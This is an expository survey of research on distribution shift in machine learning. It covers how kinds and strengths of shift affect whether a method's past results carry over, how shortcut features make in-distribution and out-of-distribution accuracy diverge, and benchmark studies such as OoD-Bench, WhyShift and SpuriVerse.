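Results from three motor conditions helped to pick a method for the fourth, but results from kitchen videos did not. The motor conditions were presumably more alike, but that explanation helps only if we can say what makes two shifts alike. Shifts can differ in kind (what changes) and in strength (how much it changes), and both affect whether a record carries over. Methods that beat ordinary training (ERM) on one kind of shift have generally not beaten it on another. In one experiment, networks trained with ERM on noisy digits lost over a third of their accuracy when the noise became slightly stronger.

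### New features and changed correlations

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) classifies shifts by what happens to features that don't determine the label, such as the stain on a tissue slide. In a diversity shift, some of these features occur in only the training data or only the test data, as when a new hospital uses a stain that was absent from training. In a correlation shift, the features occur in both, but their relation to the label changes.

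Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the new one and $z$ a value of such a feature. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one distribution, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. If the labels are equally frequent in $p$ and $q$, the two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

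Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

In the invented stain example from the opening section, half the training slides are dark. Tumour appears in 90% of the dark slides and 10% of the light ones. At each new hospital below, the stain is unrelated to the tissue.

| Stains at the new hospital | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
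|---|---|---|
| Half dark, half light | 0 | 0.40 |
| All a colour absent from training | 1 | 0 |
| All dark | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The all-dark hospital has a diversity shift because the light stain has disappeared. The measure counts a missing stain the same way as a new one, although only a new stain is unfamiliar to the model. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses a similar division but treats unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. Some features are rare in training ("low-data drift"), and an unseen feature is the extreme case, with no training examples.

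Ye and colleagues estimate the two measures on real data by training a network to tell which distribution a labelled example came from. The network's internal features capture what differs between the distributions, and the researchers sort those features by whether they occur in both. On coloured digits, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0 to 0.67 as the researchers moved the link between colour and label further from the one in training. When they instead coloured the new digits with a blue absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

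Most benchmarks turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. It is diversity shift in PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, and correlation shift in Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts).

### Does success on one kind carry over to the other?

Ye and colleagues trained networks with ERM and 15 specialized methods on all seven datasets. For each dataset, a method gained a point if it beat ERM by more than the standard error of ERM's accuracy, and lost a point if it trailed ERM by more than that. The table shows ERM and every method with a positive total on either kind of shift.

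| Method | Total on four diversity-shift datasets | Total on three correlation-shift datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off in which whatever helps with one kind hurts with the other. Across all 15 methods, the totals for the two kinds have a correlation of about −0.1. Three methods beat ERM on one kind and two on the other, and if the totals were unrelated, there would be no overlap between these groups about 63% of the time. The results suggest that a method's record on one kind is of little use for predicting its record on the other, rather than a sign that it will fail there.

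A method's record doesn't always carry over between shifts of the same kind, either. Invariant risk minimization had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, at 60.2% against ERM's 29.9%, but it was 1.8 points behind ERM on CelebA, and the difference between them on NICO was within the noise. MMD slightly beat ERM on PACS and OfficeHome but lost to it by 4.3 points on the camera traps. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the results follow any pattern within one kind of shift. They also used data from the test domain to choose settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA, so someone facing a new domain might not get even the gains seen on those datasets.

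A more specific description of what changes can be more informative. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that some ways of altering training images helped networks with changes in texture and fine image detail, such as paintings of familiar objects, but not with changes of geography. When networks trained to recognize types of business from American shopfronts were tested on French ones, their error rate roughly doubled whichever alterations the researchers used. Networks that handled artificial blur better also tended to handle real blur better, even though robustness to synthetic shifts often transfers poorly to natural ones. A past test on blurred images is therefore much more relevant to a hospital with an unsteady camera than to one in another country.

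### Relying on the most similar benchmark

If records carry over best between similar problems, one could choose the method that did best on the benchmark most like one's own problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) recommend and test this approach in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*.

The comparison began with published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods, most of them meant to stop models relying on spurious features. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, a larger relative of NICO. Scores varied about equally on the two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the rankings don't differ because one benchmark is too easy to separate the methods.

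To measure similarity, Bell and colleagues compare an ordinary model, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, with a model $M_{\text{RW}}$ that gives examples from small groups more weight in training and so gains less from using the spurious feature. Their measure is

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

where $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test data. A high $K$ means that the spurious feature causes much of the difficulty. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Unlike a simple count of how often the feature and the label go together, $K$ also depends on how easily a particular model can learn each of them.

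Bell and colleagues then treated each of eight datasets as a new problem and compared three ways to choose a method. The first picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was GroupDRO. The second averages only over benchmarks that passed their validity checks, for example that ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others, and it picked ReSample. The third picks the method that did best on the valid benchmark whose $K$ is closest to the new dataset's. The table shows the worst-group accuracy each choice produced.

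| New problem | Closest benchmark | Average over all | Average over valid | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
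| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Mean | | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Bell and colleagues count five successes out of eight for choosing a method by the closest benchmark, but one is a tie and two are wins of 0.2 points or less. On average, this strategy did slightly worse than using ReSample everywhere. Most of the loss comes from MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors and outdoors, where the strategy lost almost 8 points. Without MetaShift, it would lead by about half a point.

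MetaShift also shows a weakness in the advice, which is that the closest benchmark may not be very close. MetaShift has a $K$ of 0.18, while its closest benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a $K$ of 0.80. Waterbirds and Citybirds both have a $K$ of 1.32 because Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by giving Waterbirds new backgrounds, but few real problems have a benchmark that similar. It would be sensible to use the closest benchmark only if it is close enough, and otherwise to average over valid ones, but eight datasets are too few to show where to set the limit.

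### Stronger shifts of the same kind

Two shifts can change the same thing by different amounts. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to handwritten digits at ten levels. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 at level 1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and each further level added 0.08. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ERM and more than 20 other methods. For each method, they picked the three networks that did best at level 4 and tested them on stronger noise. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods.

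| Network | Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

Accuracy at level 4 poorly predicts accuracy at level 5, let alone level 6. Methods that perform similarly at one level can also differ widely at a higher one. With ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling were within half a point of each other at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6.

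The order of the methods held up better. Among the nine methods for which Li and colleagues report these figures, 32 of the 36 possible pairs were in the same order at levels 4 and 6 with the small network. The results at level 4 would therefore usually have been a good guide for choosing between methods, provided that the network stayed the same. CAD and VREx ranked first and third with the small network at level 4, but they took the last two places with ResNet-50. Across the whole pool of networks, those that did best under mild noise were often much worse than others under strong noise. Li and colleagues saw similar reversals on CIFAR-10 photographs altered to look dimly lit.

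A small model shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose that noise of strength $s$ reduces a classifier's accuracy to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + k s^2}}\right),$$

where $m$ measures how informative its features are on clean images and $k$ how easily noise damages them. Classifier A uses fine detail, which is informative but fragile ($m = 3$, $k = 1$), and classifier B uses overall shape ($m = 2$, $k = 0.1$).

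| Noise strength | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 97.7 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 95.4 |
| 3 | 82.9 | 92.7 |

A does better than B on both milder tests and worse on both stronger ones. The milder results give some sign of this reversal, since A lost 1.6 points between strengths 0 and 1 while B lost only 0.5. Testing at several strengths can therefore reveal more than testing at one. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in real networks. Maps of which pixels mattered most suggested that an ERM network relied on local details that noise easily destroys, while a CAD network relied more on the digit's overall structure.

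A model that handles a strong shift does not always handle milder shifts of the same kind. Li and colleagues trained networks on clean images plus strongly shifted ones, then tested them on milder shifts. Networks trained on strong noise generally coped with weaker noise too. But training on upright and steeply rotated digits could make networks worse at slight rotations than training on upright digits alone. With the dim photographs, training on level 5 helped at milder levels, but training on level 10 lowered accuracy there and even on clean photographs.

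Robustness to strong noise may carry over to weak noise because both make a digit harder to read in the same way. But a digit turned by 80 degrees isn't a harder version of one turned by 10, and a network can learn to recognize upright and steeply turned digits as separate sets of shapes without learning anything about the angles in between. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Pretraining on a large collection of images doesn't make a model robust to every kind of shift. Li and colleagues took CLIP, trained only a final layer on clean digits, and compared it with networks trained from scratch. The two were about equally accurate on clean digits, but with ResNet-50, CLIP fell more than 40 points behind at the weakest noise level. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that random pixel noise is rare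 in CLIP's training images while rotation is common.

### Shifts in a new direction

A new shift can also change something that every past shift left unchanged. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study what a model can achieve in this case in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. "Partially identified" means that the training data narrow down how badly a model could do after the next shift but don't determine it exactly.

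Two measurements are enough to show the idea. Suppose we predict a number $y$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the truth is

$$y = x_1 + \beta x_2 + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ collects everything unmeasured, some of which may also influence $x_1$ and $x_2$. In every past shift $x_1$ moved and $x_2$ didn't. We can learn the true effect of $x_1$ by watching how $y$ responds when $x_1$ moves. We can't learn $\beta$, because $x_2$ might be correlated with $y$ through a real effect or only through a hidden common cause.

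Now take a predictor $\hat{y} = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$. If the next shift moves the measurements by $a_1$ and $a_2$, its mean squared error becomes

$$R_0(b) + \big[(1 - b_1)a_1 + (\beta - b_2)a_2\big]^2,$$

where $R_0(b)$ is its error without any shift. For an example with invented numbers, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 1 before any shift, with a correlation of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0, let $\xi$ have variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with each measurement. We can then compare three predictors:

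- Ordinary regression on the unshifted data gives $\hat{y} = 1.67x_1 + 0.67x_2$.
- A protected predictor, the best one that gets the effect of $x_1$ right, is $\hat{y} = x_1 + x_2$.
- A cautious predictor ignores $x_2$ and uses $\hat{y} = x_1$.

| Next shift | Ordinary | Protected | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $x_1$ moves by 3 | 4.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $x_2$ moves by 3, and $\beta = 0$ | 4.67 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
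| $x_2$ moves by 3, and $\beta = 1$ | 1.67 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| $x_2$ moves by 3, and $\beta = -1$ | 25.67 | 37.00 | 11.00 |

The protected predictor's error stays at 1 however far $x_1$ moves, so its record is perfect. But if $x_2$ moves and $\beta$ is 0 or −1, it does worse than ordinary regression, because it can't use $x_1$ as a stand-in for the hidden cause and so relies more heavily on $x_2$. With suitable changes to $\xi$, the past data look the same for all three values of $\beta$, so we still couldn't tell which of the last three rows to expect after seeing another hundred shifts in $x_1$.

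If all we know is that $\beta$ lies between $-C$ and $C$, a shift of size $a$ in $x_2$ can add as much as

$$a^2(C + |b_2|)^2$$

to the error. For large shifts the safest choice is therefore $b_2 = 0$, which is the cautious predictor, and even then the possible loss of $a^2C^2$ remains. For small shifts, some use of $x_2$ is worth the risk. Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with any number of measurements.

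Under their theory, protection against familiar shifts doesn't always backfire. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were negatively correlated in the example, the protected predictor could rely on $x_2$ less than ordinary regression does. In Kostin and colleagues' simulations, ordinary and protected regression did about equally badly once the data shifted in unseen directions.

Using real data, Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been switched off. Two methods that guard against shifts seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG, did best when the shifted test cells had the same gene switched off. Both did worse than ordinary regression when some of the shifted test cells had a different gene switched off. A predictor built to allow for shifts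 in directions not seen in training did best there, and its advantage grew as those cells made up more of the test data. The experiment covers one type of data and small linear models, but its shifts were real interventions on cells.

### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

The most useful records in earlier sections came largely from images, where the same picture usually keeps the same label. Liu and colleagues examined tabular census and traffic data, where this is less often true. Their benchmark, WhyShift, includes 169 shifts between places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In at least 80% of these, most of the loss came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

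They trained 22 types of model with 200 settings each and tested whether accuracy before and after a shift followed a straight line, as Miller and colleagues had found on images. The table gives their seven main examples, with the points lost by one standard model, XGBoost.

| Move | What the model predicts | Points lost | Share of loss from changed relation | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
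| California to Puerto Rico | High income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
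| Younger to older Californians | High income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits much better in the last two rows, where changed inputs caused most of the loss. Liu and colleagues made the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages, because changed inputs rarely dominated in their natural data. Among the other five, the fit doesn't get steadily worse as the share rises, so we can't judge from the share alone how reliable ordinary accuracy will be. The ranking of methods also varied considerably between moves, even when the task and training state stayed the same and only the destination changed.

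A remedy for one of these shifts may not help with another. Liu and colleagues noticed that moving a Californian income model to Puerto Rico changed the relation most for educated people in jobs such as management and teaching, and guessed that language played a part. When they added each person's English proficiency to the data, the loss in accuracy fell from about 10 points to 2. The same addition did not help significantly in South Dakota. Both places have economies different from California's, and before the experiment the two shifts could easily have been mistaken for the same kind.

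### Judging similarity before the shift arrives

Most of these ways to compare shifts need information that nobody has in advance. Ye and colleagues need labelled examples from the new distribution to estimate diversity and correlation shift, and Liu and colleagues need them to find where the relation has changed. Bell and colleagues can compute $K$ from existing data, but only if someone has already labelled the groups, which requires guessing which feature will mislead the model.

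Unlabelled data from the new place can reveal some shifts but not others. A hospital can train a classifier to tell its own slides from the old ones, and the classifier will readily detect a new stain. It will find nothing if the slides look the same but their relation to the diagnosis has changed. People can miss shifts too, since they can hardly tell ImageNetV2 from ImageNet, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a noticeable correlation shift between them.

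One can check beforehand which kinds of shift the record covers. In Kostin and colleagues' linear setting, one can identify from the training data which directions past shifts covered, though not which direction comes next. A hospital can likewise list what differed among the sites where a classifier has worked, such as the scanner, the stain and the age of the patients. If all those sites used the same make of scanner, their results are no evidence of how the classifier will perform with another make, however many sites there were.

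## How a model can pass past shifts by a shortcut and fail the next

Past results can be misleading if they depend on a shortcut. If the shortcut works at every past hospital, the models that rely on it most may have the best records, but their performance will also drop the most when it stops working. A model with two features can show this. Researchers have found the same pattern in some real data, though they disagree about how much it matters.

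### Two features

Suppose a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and a classifier sees two measurements:

$$x_{\text{core}} = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = a\,y + \varepsilon_2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent normal noise terms with variance 1. In the tumour case, the core feature might be the shape of the cells, and the spurious feature might be the darkness of the stain. Only $a$ depends on the domain. At $a = 1$ the stain predicts the label as well as cell shape does, at $a = 0$ it is useless, and at $a = -1$ it predicts the wrong label as strongly as cell shape predicts the right one.

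The classifier adds $w$ times the spurious feature to the core feature and predicts the sign of the sum. When $y = +1$, the sum has mean $1 + wa$ and variance $1 + w^2$, so it is positive with probability

$$\text{acc}(w, a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + wa}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right).$$

By symmetry, the accuracy is the same when $y = -1$. The table shows the accuracy of five classifiers, with $a = 1$ as the training distribution.

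| Weight on the spurious feature ($w$) | $a = 1$ (training) | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0$ | $a = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.25 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 57.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

Comparing the top and bottom rows shows that the classifier with $w = 1$ beats the one with $w = 0$ whenever $(1 + a)/\sqrt{2}$ is greater than 1, or $a$ is above 0.414. If every past shift met that condition, the shortcut classifier has the better record, however long the record is. A hospital that chose it for that reason would get predictions no better than chance at $a = -1$.

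This can happen without any mistake in training. For a given $a$, the most accurate classifier of this form has $w = a$, so ordinary training at $a = 1$ will settle on $w = 1$ if it has enough data, and more data of the same kind makes that outcome more certain.

Someone who compares only average accuracy may still choose the shortcut classifier when the record includes a few reversals. Suppose $a$ was 1 on most past shifts and $-1$ on the rest, which are the reversals. The shortcut classifier has the higher average until reversals make up about 19% of the record. Choosing it is correct if the next shift comes from the same mix and only average accuracy matters. A hospital that needs 75% accuracy everywhere should look at the worst result instead.

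The record can also show which classifier relies on the shortcut. Between $a = 1$ and $a = 0.5$ the shortcut classifier loses more than 6 points and the other loses none, so comparing their losses would favour the one that still works after the reversal. But this works only if the shortcut has already weakened somewhere, because neither classifier has lost anything if the stain had the same relation to the label at every past hospital.

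A shortcut can also fail without reversing. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove that in linear regression an extra spurious feature lowers in-distribution (ID) error but raises out-of-distribution (OOD) error if the amount of noise in the feature changes enough. In the example above, suppose $a$ stays at 1 but the standard deviation of the noise in the stain triples. The classifier with $w = 1$ falls from 92.1% to 73.6%, while the one with $w = 0$ stays at 84.1%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that when a shift makes the core and spurious features independent, as in the $a = 0$ column, learning the spurious feature can reduce ID loss but raises a lower bound on OOD loss.

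The shape of the plot of OOD against ID accuracy for the five classifiers also depends heavily on the shift. At $a = 0.5$, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to $w = 0.5$ and then falls. At $a = 0$ and $a = -1$, it falls throughout. If the shortcut became more reliable than in training, OOD accuracy would rise throughout. So even if a mild past shift produced a rising line, the next shift may not.

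### Falling lines in real data

Teney and colleagues looked for such declines in Camelyon17, the lymph-node data. They took Koh and colleagues' ten networks and retrained only the last layer of each from scratch, using ten new random seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data (epochs). This gave 1,000 classifiers.

In nearly all of the ten networks, longer training of the last layer went with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. For some networks, the decline is visible only in an enlarged plot. The new seeds made little difference.

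To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in sets of 24, penalizing each one for responding to the same features as the others. Many of these had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary ones. Across the whole collection, as ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell, as in the $a = 0.5$ column above.

They then trained models on five more datasets without the diversity penalty. They compared ordinary training with simple variants, such as balancing the classes, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch.

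| Dataset | Task | Change in the test data | ID against OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Name the paper's subject | Different years | Clear decline |
| Waterbirds | Tell two types of bird apart | Link between bird and background reversed | Clear decline |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst group of comments | Decline after full fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
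| Yearbook portraits | Tell men from women | Different years | Mostly rising, slight decline at the top |
| Hospital readmissions | Predict whether a patient soon returns | Different years | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets. Only the first two are clear throughout, and one of those, Waterbirds, is artificial and designed around a reversal. The preprint result is more persuasive because nobody arranged for its shortcuts to fail. Teney and colleagues also found declines, often unremarked, in other researchers' published results, including results on three natural language inference benchmarks.

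On Camelyon17, methods that use extra knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments, so a decline doesn't mean that models have to give up ID accuracy.

### Why a larger study saw no decline

Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling line in any of their 172 plots, although their data included Camelyon17. How can both results be right?

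Teney and colleagues answered this by replotting their own ordinary classifiers, keeping only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks on one plot. The decline disappeared, leaving a vertical line like those Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the number of epochs had removed most of the variation that produced the decline, and the networks differed so much in overall OOD accuracy that pooling them hid the trend within each one.

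Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose we keep only the classifiers in the two-feature table with at least 91.5% ID accuracy. That leaves $w = 0.75$ and $w = 1$, whose accuracies differ by 0.2 points ID and by 8 points at $a = -1$. A plot would show an almost vertical line, and measurement error could easily hide its slight tilt. The selection also removes the classifiers that would have done best after the reversal.

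Wenzel and colleagues made this kind of selection. They tried many learning rates and numbers of epochs on a subset of their experiments, then kept four combinations that included the best-performing models for each architecture. This may have removed many of the models that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy.

It can't be the whole explanation, though, because their study also included networks fine-tuned on as few as ten images per class, which have low ID accuracy. But a network trained on so few images has probably learned the core features badly too, and will do worse everywhere. A falling line appears only if some networks have lower ID accuracy because they rely less on a shortcut, and varying the architecture or the amount of data may produce few of those.

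Wenzel and colleagues' result is a reason to prefer the more accurate of two quite different networks, while Teney and colleagues' result is a reason not to let ID accuracy alone decide how long to train a given network. Teney and colleagues say the frequency of declines is hard to estimate, and their six datasets can't establish it.

If a supplier tunes every candidate for the highest ID accuracy and tests only the survivors on past shifts, the track record will leave out any discarded candidate that would have handled those shifts better. Teney and colleagues criticize the study that introduced Spawrious, a benchmark of spurious correlations, for this reason. The study reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance, but all its methods had 98–99% ID accuracy, which left too little variation to see one clearly.

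### Label noise can reverse the line

Wrong labels in the training data can also make a more accurate model less robust. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this happens when a network fits the training data perfectly, wrong labels included, and has many irrelevant features available. The core features can't account for a wrong label, so the network memorizes it using irrelevant ones, such as a patch of background. The effects of these memorized details may largely cancel out on new data from the training distribution, but they can add up under a shift that moves many of the details in an unfavourable direction.

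They prove this for a linear classifier whose core features alone could give every correct label, and for a shift that leaves those features untouched. Suppose the classifier also uses $k$ irrelevant features. The theorem has three conditions:

- The weight on each irrelevant feature is between $\tau$ and $M$ in size.
- The shift pushes against these weights, by an average of at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight.
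- Before the shift, no example's score is further than $C$ from the decision boundary, and $C$ is smaller than the total push $k\tau\gamma$.

For an example that the classifier places on the positive side, the probability that the shift moves it across the boundary is then at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(k\tau\gamma - C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies randomly in each feature. Take invented values of $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$. With 40 irrelevant features the total push is 2, which only equals the margin, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 60 the classifier changes its answer at least 56% of the time, and with 100 almost 99% of the time. Each weight is small, but there are many of them.

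The condition on the shift's direction is the hardest to meet. This theorem needs a shift that opposes what the classifier has learned, whereas Miller and colleagues derived a rising line by assuming a shift in an unrelated direction. Sanyal and colleagues met the condition in their simulations by checking the trained classifier's weights and moving each irrelevant feature in the direction opposite to its weight. As they turned the shift towards a neutral direction, the line began to rise again. A shift that nobody has aimed at the model will usually be less harmful, unless the training data contain a shortcut that the shift breaks.

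Sanyal and colleagues included such a shortcut in their image experiments. One experiment used a version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit's colour is a misleading clue to its label. They gave some training digits the wrong label and trained networks of different widths until the networks fitted every label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together at the two lower levels of label noise, but at the two higher levels OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

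The other experiment used satellite images. 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing of world region and land use type, so a network could guess the label partly by recognizing the region. The OOD test images came from later years and did not follow the pairing. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned about 400 networks with different architectures, widths and training settings.

| Training labels | How far the networks fitted them | ID against OOD accuracy |
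|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfectly | Rising |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Perfectly | Falling |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Not perfectly | Rising, but more weakly than with clean labels |

The last row includes networks that stopped training early. Including them seems to restore the rising line, because a network that stops in time hasn't yet memorized the wrong labels. But the row also includes narrower networks and ones with stronger regularization (penalties that discourage large weights), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping.

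In a further test, Sanyal and colleagues kept the noisy labels but removed the pairing of region and label. ID and OOD accuracy were then almost uncorrelated. On these images, the two were negatively correlated only when both the noise and the shortcut were present.

The two-feature model produces a falling line without any wrong labels because its five classifiers differ only in how much they use the shortcut. Real networks also differ in how well they have learned the core features, and learning those better raises both accuracies. Whether the line rises or falls depends on which difference is larger, and memorizing wrong labels may increase the differences in reliance on irrelevant features. Teney and colleagues found declines without adding label noise, so the line can also fall without Sanyal and colleagues' conditions.

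A noise level of 0.5 is also far higher than most carefully labelled datasets would have. Lower levels might still matter in large datasets. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of labels flipped, adding training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The share of wrong labels stayed constant, but their number grew, and the classifier put weight on more irrelevant features to fit them. With clean labels, more data improved both.

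### More than one shortcut

A model can resist one shortcut and still depend on another. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text, without further training, and measured accuracy on the worst group in two datasets. CelebA, the portraits with a misleading link between gender and hair colour, has one shortcut, and UrbanCars has two. The task in UrbanCars is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can suggest the wrong answer.

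The models' accuracy on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but only 0.27 with their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Someone who picked the most accurate of the three on ImageNet would have chosen the one that scored 73.6% on UrbanCars, almost 13 points below a model that was less than 2 points behind it on ImageNet.

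Larger models did not reliably avoid shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were mixed, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, although this comparison didn't hold the architecture fixed.

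UrbanCars images are made by pasting cars and objects onto backgrounds, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Still, a good record on new backgrounds is no evidence that a model can perform well without the second object.

### Can a model learn to avoid shortcuts it hasn't met?

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to avoid some shortcuts helps it avoid others. If each shortcut were a separate problem, even training on a hundred of them would not help with the next. The paper's benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 spurious correlations that mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For example, a model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

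The researchers began with 11,225 questions from existing benchmarks that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o, and then human reviewers, picked out the errors that a misleading feature seemed to have caused. For each of the 194 remaining questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate with the feature present. Each of the 124 cases they kept has one real picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature.

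All 15 models tested, from 2025 or earlier, did worse than random guessing on the real pictures. The best scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions, especially for GPT-4o, which had already answered them incorrectly.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy on real pictures with unseen correlations and on ordinary questions, averaged over five random splits of the data.

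| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B: unseen correlations | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: unseen correlations | Qwen: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Real pictures with shortcuts | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with shortcuts | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures plus ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

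Training on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on correlations it had never seen, and the gain carried over to real pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general habit of attending to the whole scene. They attribute the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions to the models' earlier reliance on shortcuts there too.

But the models may have passed this test by a shortcut. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that more than 60% of the correct answers in SpuriVerse are option B. A model that always chose B would beat every model in the table that wasn't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on some of the questions could teach a model to prefer B, which would raise its score on unseen correlations and lower it on ordinary questions, much as in the table.

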